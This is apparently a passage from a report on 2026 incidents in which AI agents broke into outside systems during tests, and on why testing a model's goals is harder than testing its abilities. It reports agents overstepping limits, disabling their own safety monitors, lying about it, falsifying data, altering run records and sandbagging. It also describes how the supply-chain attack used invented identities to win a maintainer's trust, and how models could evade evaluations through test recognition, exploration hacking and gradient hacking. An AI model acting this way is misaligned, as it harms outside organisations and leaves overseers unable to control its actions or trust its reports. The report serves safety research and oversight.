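Anthropic had held the evidence for months and found it within two days of starting to look. Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed it. The evidence was in only six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. A developer has to search all its records to find events this rare, and it will probably need AI models to do much of the reading.

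### Three days at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

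AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. It also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the harmful activity. Anthropic gave only the month of its earliest incident, so its delays are ranges.

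| Incident | Activity began | Who noticed first | Delay before the organisation running the test knew | Delay before the public knew who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | Anthropic, in a later review | 12 to 16 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
| AISI's cyber test | 25 July | AISI | 3 days | 10 days |

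AISI detected the activity fastest because it was monitoring its network, but that monitoring was general-purpose and took three days to catch it. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of its own tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### More cases from training and internal use

The public learned of at least one other incident only through the press. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

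*OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes alleged activity that lasted three months. OpenAI models also broke into websites of Australia's public health authority, according to Al Bayan's *«وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في «أوبن إيه آي» يعطلون أنظمة مراقبتهم*, an Arabic article based on Financial Times reporting. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which is based on a Reuters report.

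Incidents also occurred during ordinary work inside the company. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine coding had weakened the systems that monitor them. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a monitor from a program and then told the user that it had not. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and that OpenAI does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times'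 *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more copy in use. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model involved and models derived from it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a broader pause on 18 August. OpenAI also kept many training and testing jobs for Astra on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

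Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. OODA Loop reports that most of this training had resumed by early September, but that some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

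These pauses were short, but the companies lost time on their most advanced models, and the pauses came within weeks of the harm. An actual break-in is much harder to dismiss than an unclear result in a biology test.

### Did the warning come too late?

A pessimist can say that the danger came before testing was finished. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not going to release it. Models had the opportunity to do harm during the tests that were supposed to show whether they were dangerous. The discoveries also depended on one another. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its records. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, Anthropic might not have checked in July.

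Anthropic wrote that its auditing of the models' behaviour before release also "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Moderates can answer that none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Agents stole data and credentials, and people contained the damage. The incidents also revealed dangers that nobody had tested for properly. Anthropic has since added a test in which the model gets a broken task with no permitted solution, to see whether it goes outside the limits. A developer that learns from small accidents does not need to list every threat in advance.

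OpenAI also expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The pause rule would have changed the decision of 27 June if staff had followed it, because they are now expected to stop when they are unsure.

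Pessimists are right that harm can occur before testing is finished. Policies that treat release as the start of the danger are therefore out of date, and tests of dangerous abilities need containment and monitoring from the first run. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had several warnings weeks ahead, and the later pauses suggest that it could have acted on them, so the case does not show that warnings come too late to use. The incidents are better evidence that developers will miss or excuse early signs than that the signs will be absent.

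### When an incident is a reliable warning

Incidents can be a second source of warning only for dangers that first appear on a small scale. Computer break-ins do, because an AI agent can steal a few hundred rows of data long before any agent can disable a power grid. A biological attack might come without such a warning, because the first person to succeed with a model's help could cause the catastrophe, and earlier failures might go unnoticed in a private laboratory.

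Harmful actions can also go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, even though the agents in these cases were often careless about leaving traces. Suppose that agents take 100 unauthorised actions in a month and people notice 80 percent of them. A year later, more capable agents take 200 a month but hide them well enough that people notice only 10 percent. The number of known incidents falls from 80 to 20, and the developer may conclude that its models have become safer when they are misbehaving twice as often.

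Monitoring is most useful for warning when the monitored agents cannot change it, but there are early signs that some can. METR found that the agents at OpenAI had researched ways to alter the records of their own runs because they expected the scorer to read those records. About 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all on a small scale. The October incidents show that an agent can also remove a monitor during routine work, for reasons its developer cannot explain.

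People outside the company also have to learn what happened. Hugging Face could see an AI agent in its systems but could not tell whose it was. By staying silent about the German wiki, OpenAI deprived other developers of a reason to check their own tests sooner.

Investigators then have to find the cause, or the developer may fix only the weakness that the agents used. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July kept its agents off the internet for about two days. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later identified two alignment problems as well. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes these as "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular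 training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's broader training pause lasted two weeks.

On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's controls. The practices include attacking the controls in trials before relying on them, and sending any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. A Senate bill introduced in September would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security. As of late October it was still in committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The 72 hours might start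 only when the company learns of the incident, in which case the rule would do little about delays like the three months in which Anthropic did not know of an incident.

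## Why abilities are easier to test for than goals

When two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring in October, the company could establish what they had done but had no satisfying explanation of why. The incidents proved that the agents were able to do this, but not what they would do with a better opportunity.

An AI agent's goals are much harder to test for than its abilities. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a single success is enough to show that a model has an ability. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks like it, unless it cheated and nobody noticed. But a model that behaves well throughout a test may have the goals its developers intended, or it may have other goals and behave well because someone is watching, and the record of the test looks the same in both cases.

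Bad behaviour in a test reveals more about a model's goals than good behaviour does. Testers sometimes set up a honeypot, a situation in which a model seems to have a chance to do harm unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart note that a honeypot can expose a misaligned model but can never provide robust evidence that a model is aligned. Similarly, success on a test of ability proves more than failure does.

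Testers can check a negative result for an ability by training the model and testing it again. If a model fails to write working attack code, they can train it on examples and retest it. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This check doesn't work for goals. Training a well-behaved model to misbehave would show only that it can learn to misbehave. Training it to behave better might improve its goals or might just teach it what testers like to see, and it would pass the next test either way.

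Testers also can't safely create the situation they care about most. They would have to give a model a real chance to seize power to see whether it would do so.

### Hubinger's four kinds of test

Evan Hubinger's 2023 case for responsible scaling policies relied on *When can we trust model evaluations?*, an analysis he had published earlier that year. It covers tests of capability and tests of propensity, which he calls alignment evaluations.

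He sorts these tests into four kinds and asks what has to be true for testers to trust each one.

| Kind of test | What testers do | Condition for trusting the result | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, without training on the task | Give the model tasks and record what it does | The model is not gaming the test | Abilities and goals |
| Behaviour, after reinforcement learning | Reward the model for succeeding at the task, then measure its success | The model does not avoid the actions that would earn the reward | Mainly abilities |
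| Behaviour, after training on examples | Train the model on some examples and test it on others from the same random mix | The model cannot interfere with its own training | Abilities |
| Understanding | Assess how well people understand the model's inner workings | Hubinger wrote "???" | Goals, if anyone can make it work |

Most tests in 2023 were of the first kind. These tests don't penalise wrong answers, so a model that recognises one can give whatever answer suits it. Hubinger expects models to become better at recognising tests than testers are at disguising them, because checking whether something is real is often easier than faking it.

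He takes an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knew. A model could behave well until it was shown those factors. It could check them with a single multiplication, but testers couldn't produce them, so they couldn't trigger the bad behaviour in a test. The example shows how a model could pass every test that people can build, though it doesn't prove that recognising a test is always easier than disguising one. Such a model would also behave well through most of its real use. To trust tests of the first kind, testers therefore need some independent reason to believe that the model isn't gaming them.

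Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a model to hide an ability, because the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. However, it can strengthen only what the model does at least once. Hubinger imagines testers rewarding a model for renting cloud servers and training other models on them. The model could hide this ability through what he calls exploration hacking, which means deliberately never succeeding, so that there is nothing to reward.

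If a model might be hiding an ability, testers can first train it on human demonstrations of easier versions of the task. If the model can't tell which versions people are able to demonstrate, it doesn't know when holding back is safe. This works less well for goals. Testers could train a model to search its own workings for hidden bad goals, using other models they have already caught as examples. But a model with hidden goals would know that nobody had caught it yet, so it could infer that nobody could demonstrate the right answer in its case.

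In the third kind of test, testers might train the model on a random half of a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, then test it on the rest. The model sees the correct answers during training, so it can't avoid them by not exploring. It would have to arrange its own thinking so that the training failed, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. For instance, it might commit itself to failing badly whenever it noticed a change in its goals, which would push the training away from changing them. Gradient hacking would take detailed knowledge of how training affects the model. Hubinger thinks people can probably trust these tests until models are well beyond human ability, unless a model can edit its own weights or store its commitments in a database.

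Both kinds of training test make the model do the task, so they show what it can learn to do but almost nothing about what it would choose to do. Hubinger hoped that tests of understanding would fill this gap, perhaps by tracking a model's inner workings throughout training to make sure it never became deceptive. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure understanding reliably.

### The treacherous turn

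In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of how an AI's good behaviour can mislead people. In his story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, so engineers build smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. After years of this, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. A research group then develops a more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. As the AI gets smarter, its behaviour makes the group more confident in it, until they let it out and disaster follows.

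Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a case in which a weak AI cooperates, increasingly so as it gets smarter, and then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The AI doesn't need an unusual motive to do this. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, points out that a weak agent may gain more from trade than it could take by force, and that people can still shut it down or change its goals.

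The people in Bostrom's story are right about the trend, but they wrongly extend it past the point where the AI's best strategy changes. All their data come from before that point.

In one of the two variations Bostrom adds, the AI does not care about its own survival, because it expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might malfunction in a way that reassures them. They would shut it down, believe they had learned something and trust the next system more.

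In the other variation, the AI may hide nothing during testing. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An earlier test for deception would have found nothing, because the AI had not yet thought of the plan.

### How much a clean test should reassure

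Passing a test is evidence that a model has good goals to the extent that a misaligned model would have failed it. If good and bad goals always produced the same behaviour, passing would be no evidence at all, and any model already in use might have bad goals it has not yet acted on. But misaligned models may reveal their goals by mistake.

Let $m$ be the chance, before the test, that a model is misaligned, and $d$ the chance that the test catches a misaligned model. If the test never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

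$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean test}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)}$$

Suppose the chance $m$ that a model is misaligned is 20 percent before testing. If the test would catch a misaligned model half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent. If the test would catch one only 5 percent of the time, a clean result lowers it to 0.19/0.99, or about 19 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

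The table adds a test that catches 95 percent of misaligned models, and a pessimist who starts at 90 percent.

| Chance of catching a misaligned model | Chance of misalignment after a clean test, starting at 20% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 11% | 82% |
| 5% | 19% | About 90% |

A moderate and a pessimist can agree on how good the test is and still draw opposite conclusions from a clean result. Only a very sensitive test would bring their conclusions much closer.

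Repeating the test may not help either. A detection rate of 50 percent could mean that every misaligned model has a 50 percent chance of being caught on each test, so ten clean tests in a row would lower the chance of misalignment from 20 percent to about 0.02 percent. It could also mean that half of all misaligned models are always caught and the other half never are. The first clean test would then lower the chance to 11 percent, and further tests would not lower it any more. A developer would see the same clean results in both cases, so it needs to know something about how models hide their goals before it can tell whether many clean tests are strong evidence of alignment.

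If harmless models fail a test more often than misaligned ones, a failure makes misalignment less likely. Suppose that 10 percent of well-intentioned models do something in the test that looks bad, perhaps because they misunderstand the task, but only 5 percent of careful misaligned models do. A clean result then raises the chance of misalignment slightly, from 20 to about 21 percent, and a failure lowers it to 11 percent.

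The detection rate $d$ can also fall as models learn to recognise tests. When it does, cleaner results don't prove that the models' goals have improved, just as a drop in known incidents doesn't prove that their behaviour has.

The agents in the 2026 incidents often misbehaved in plain sight, which suggests that tests can still catch a good deal. But this is evidence about models that are careless or not trying to hide. Testers can't infer from it how often they would catch a model that hides well, because they don't know which models they have missed.

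### From "it cannot" to "it would not"

Policies base their thresholds on capabilities because developers can measure capabilities. Below a threshold, a developer can argue that the model cannot do the harm, whatever its goals are.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers might argue for safety as models get stronger. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. At first, developers can argue that the model is unable to cause one. They can then rely on control, the argument that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the model even if it tried. After that, they must argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. Eventually people may have to rely on the judgement of AI advisers whom they have reason to trust.

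The argument that an AI is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities may stop holding fairly early. Clymer and colleagues think an AI able to automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as copying itself across the internet and making money by doing so.

Control lets a developer put off the question of goals for longer. The developer assumes that the model is looking for the best way to cause a catastrophe. Human testers then look for such strategies and check whether the model could carry them out despite the restrictions. But this argument also depends on the model's abilities being limited. As *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains, once a model is about as capable as human experts, testers struggle to show that they have thought of everything it might try. If another AI does the monitoring, the developer also has to show that the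 monitor is trustworthy, which raises the question of the monitor's goals.

To show that a model is trustworthy, a developer must first show that it behaved well wherever people could reliably judge its behaviour, and then that it will keep behaving well in real use, including in situations that no test covered. Clymer and colleagues suggest expanding a model's use in stages. If individual copies begin to misbehave at random, the developer can see the rate of misbehaviour rising, and several AI monitors can keep a single failure from becoming a disaster.

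Staged use offers much less protection against many copies misbehaving together. Models that were waiting for an opportunity could all act at once, with no earlier rise in failures. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers will probably first rely on these less established arguments when models are more dangerous, so mistakes will do more harm.

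Tests would have to be extremely sensitive to support such an argument on their own. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If every misaligned model would cause one, a developer starting from a 20 percent chance of misalignment would need a clean result from a test that catches 99.6 percent of misaligned models to get down to that level. If only one misaligned model in ten would cause a catastrophe, the test would still have to catch about 96 percent.

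### Anthropic's argument about goals

Anthropic has started to make this kind of argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that the company's models would cause harm on their own in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). They wrote it as practice for requirements that might apply later, because the parts of the company's scaling policy that had taken effect so far mainly covered misuse by people.

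Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective" assessments of whether a model had reached its threshold for automated research. The company turned to assessing models' goals because that capability had become too hard to judge.

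The report argues that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across different situations. The argument has three parts, which correspond to the terms in the Bayesian calculation. First, Anthropic considers its training methods unlikely to produce such goals, so $m$ is low. Second, its assessment of the model found no evidence of them, which is the clean test. Third, Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment, so $d$ is high. Anthropic does not think any one of these claims is enough by itself.

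The third claim is also an argument from inability. Anthropic no longer argues only that the model can't do the dangerous thing, but it still relies on the model being unable to hide that it wants to. Similarly, in April, Anthropic didn't believe that Claude Mythos Preview was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, although earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing.

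Anthropic acknowledges that the first claim also has limits. It rests partly on experience with Opus 4.5, a similar and not much weaker model that people had already used widely without seeing significant signs of consistent bad goals. The same claim about a model that differed sharply from its predecessor would have less support.

Anthropic considers it possible in principle that a model could avoid any behaviour that might expose it, even over months of public use. But it thinks a model at or below the level of early 2026 is very unlikely to start doing so without earlier failures that gave people a warning. This is the moderate's answer to Bostrom, and it means the argument about goals also depends on gradual growth. If models gradually learn to hide their goals, some should do it badly first, but there may be no such warning if the ability arrives suddenly or if developers train away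 the clumsy attempts without changing the goals behind them.

### Habryka's objection

In the comments under METR's post on responsible scaling policies, Oliver Habryka wrote in 2023 that he thought most of the danger came from things like deceptive models and treacherous turns, which researchers had made almost no progress in identifying. He therefore expected developers to train their models to seem less dangerous until the models were powerful or widespread enough to take over. He wanted a threshold that nobody could game and that would almost completely stop AI development.

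One reader replied that a developer could avoid the problem by testing capabilities, because it would be very hard for models trained mainly to predict text to deceive testers about what they could do. The reader was 95 percent confident of this. The reply supports stopping at a capability threshold, but doesn't help a developer that has crossed the threshold and wants to continue.

Another reader argued that people could be badly wrong about a model even if it never tried to deceive them. A model might follow a harmless rule of thumb while it had little power, then search much more widely for ways to achieve its goal once it had a lot. If training never gave it that much power, its good behaviour would be genuine but a poor guide to how it would act with more.

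In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger deliberately left this part of his plan unspecified. That answers Habryka only if developers actually stop when they reach it.

### Where the asymmetry weakens

Tests of ability are easier to trust than tests of goals only if testers can get a model to try. A model can hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The inability argument then depends on the model's goals, because the developer must first trust the model to do its best.

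In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, Carlsmith (2023) states the assumption that lets people test a model's abilities separately from its goals. The assumption is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, they can get it to do the task with existing training methods. Checking can be easy even when the task is hard. People who couldn't break into a certain computer might still be able to tell when a model had done so.

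If the hypothesis is true, sandbagging is manageable for much of what policies now test. But exploration hacking is possible when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on a task that nobody can demonstrate. Barnett and Thiergart think that training won't fix sandbagging on superhuman abilities or on kinds of attack that no human has discovered, because testers have no examples to train on. Some dangerous tasks are also hard to check, such as designing a pathogen that nobody can safely make.

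Redwood Research worries less about gradient hacking than about "more boring failures" of training. A model may do better with a strategy unlike any human's than by copying human examples, or it may need more examples than testers have. In either case, the model could fail a test after training without having hidden anything.

The gap could also narrow if testing for goals gets easier. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of a goal, and people may learn to read goals more directly from a model's internal workings. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers might then only need to check whether a model's reasoning involves waiting for a chance to misbehave, rather than whether any input could trigger bad behaviour. In 2024 they judged that methods for reading a model's internals were not yet precise enough to support a cautious safety case, and in February 2026 Anthropic still described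 its own use of them on recent models as limited.

Even a perfect reading of a model's current plans could miss the danger. Someone who examined Bostrom's AI before it planned to use the electrodes would have found a genuine goal of making its sponsor happy. To see the danger, they would also have needed to work out how a more capable AI would pursue that goal.

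## What tests for misaligned goals have found

To test how a model tends to behave, researchers usually build a situation in which breaking a rule would help it finish its task, then count how often it breaks the rule. They also plant a hidden goal in a model to see whether auditors can find it, and look for traces of goals in a model's internal workings.

### An attack that nobody asked for

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Other models had recently carried out such attacks in real life.

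AISI simulated a hard cybersecurity test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other language models produced the response to each of Astra's actions, and Astra could not reach a real network or software project. Astra ran without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how an attack unfolded. After receiving a summary of the failed attempts, Astra proposed attacking a target outside the test. It found a suitable piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities, which it used to send harmless contributions that won a simulated reviewer's trust and to post comments supporting its own work. The reviewer approved the malicious code.

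GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. On 3 September, OpenAI had published a lower figure for Astra of 12 percent (60 of 499 runs). AISI published its own account on 28 September. The 12 and 29.2 percent figures may not count the same thing, so the difference between them is not evidence of a trend.

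The wording of the task made a large difference. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. With so few attacks, the true rate could be from about 0.05 to 1.4 percent, but even 1.4 percent is far below 12 percent. Astra's tendency to attack outsiders therefore depends on what the instructions mention, so a developer can't treat it as one fixed number.

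AISI examined the reasoning in a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead to an attack, and in all of them Astra had considered what was in scope for its task. OpenAI reports that Astra often asked for permission (81 percent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic messages (27 percent). These messages told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting that they were probably automatic. The two older models never asked for permission.

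The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the target is fake, the test overstates the danger. But in some earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly claimed that parts of their environment were simulated, and then acted outside their limits. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even when it recognised that its target was real.

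AISI recorded GPT-5.6 Sol and other models breaking rules in ordinary cyber tests that nobody had designed to tempt them. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of these tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

AISI could design the supply-chain test because it already knew what to look for. It concluded that past incidents are a valuable guide to testing, but that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown. It called finding such failures "an urgent and open technical question".

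### Better results for the same model

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra behaves much better than Sol. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in six tests described in OpenAI's system card, with AISI's result in the last row. The figures in the first four rows are for maximum reasoning effort, except those for the message board, where the card does not state the level.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
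|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed a command that an automatic reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a honeypot during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a research task run by Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
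| Completed a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on them. It designed the honeypot test in response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and hid a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test system, where a model could steal it by attacking something outside its task. Sol attacked the hiding place in more than half its runs, while Astra never did, although it solved only 1.3 percent of the tasks honestly.

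OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training, but not in situations designed to resemble this honeypot, so the result is some evidence that the training generalised to an unfamiliar situation. However, Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol did in AISI's simulation, which also involved hard cyber tasks and a forbidden shortcut.

One possible explanation is that Astra may have learned to leave its own test system alone without learning to do the same with other people's software. Ability probably matters too. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so GPT-5.5's score of zero may partly reflect attacks it tried and failed to complete. But ability is unlikely to explain everything, because Astra also engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than the older models.

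A developer that had run only the first six tests would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol on every measure. OpenAI warns that the honeypot test covers just two planted services, and that finding no attacks on them does not show that Astra would respect other limits.

Instructions can also account for much of an improvement. The office-work figures come from runs without OpenAI's standing instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. With those instructions, Sol's rate fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, while Astra's fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent.

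OpenAI also tested both models on 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had each model write a new ending, with a language model simulating the software tools' responses. An AI monitor then graded the endings for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

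Astra reached level 3 in 34 tasks and Sol in 73, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Neither reached level 4, where the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. In one level-3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.

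Astra's rate is about one serious violation per 1,600 tasks, so a million similar tasks would produce roughly 630. Most would probably come from pushing too hard to finish a job. A monitor that checks each task separately could still miss a broader plan that a model spreads over many tasks.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In the internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Punto Informatico also links the decision to the kind of unauthorised attack that AISI had found in the earlier model.

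This is the clearest case of a propensity test stopping a release. OpenAI had just released a model at its Critical level for cyberattack, so high ability was evidently not enough to stop the next one. The company gave up a finished product because of how it behaved, while competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. But the test worked only because the model misbehaved where OpenAI could see it.

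Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

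Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are falling behind. He may be right, but an unchanged score could also mean that training is improving as fast as models are becoming harder to align. Deciding between these readings requires some idea of how often models recognise that they are being tested.

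### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by reading the model's written reasoning and calculating the share of runs in which it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this share had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent over an experimental OpenAI training run.

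The figures for GPT-6 Astra a year later were higher, though they come from different tests. At extra-high reasoning effort, Apollo found verbalized evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra later showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo tested Astra for only three days, in six artificial environments. In one, the model worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models and could falsify the data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm models, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations about earlier falsification, it repeated false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

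Astra's results are impressive, but Apollo did not treat them as substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. It cited the short testing period and the model's frequent awareness that it was being tested.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness could distort such a result. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a share $a$ of runs, and misbehaves at a rate $r$ in the others. Testers then observe

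$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-a)\,r, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{1-a}$$

Apollo observed a rate of 0.17 percent in the data task. If Astra had recognised half of those runs as tests, its rate in the other half would be 0.34 percent, which is still very low. If it had recognised 90 percent of them, the rate in the rest would be 1.7 percent, and at 99 percent it would be 17 percent.

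Test results can still be informative when a model recognises half its tests. But testers count only the cases where the model writes that it is being tested, and it may recognise other tests without mentioning them. It may also be best at recognising the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, because an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat looks suspicious. Testers could then observe no misbehaviour, however often the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test.

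Mowshowitz thinks Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it. He considers it safe to assume that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. If they are always aware, $1-a$ falls to zero and the test results give no information about how the model behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested.

OpenAI uses several methods to correct for the problem. In its replay of employees' coding tasks, for example, it removed every case in which either model had voiced evaluation awareness and compared the rest. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer in the full set. This makes it less likely that Astra scored better only because it noticed more tests, but the method can't remove cases in which a model noticed a test without saying so.

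Replaying real work also gives a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. Astra's output showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of replays, far less often than in Apollo's environments. The rate was 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI also asked Sol to identify the real session when shown it alongside Astra's replay. Sol chose the replay 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

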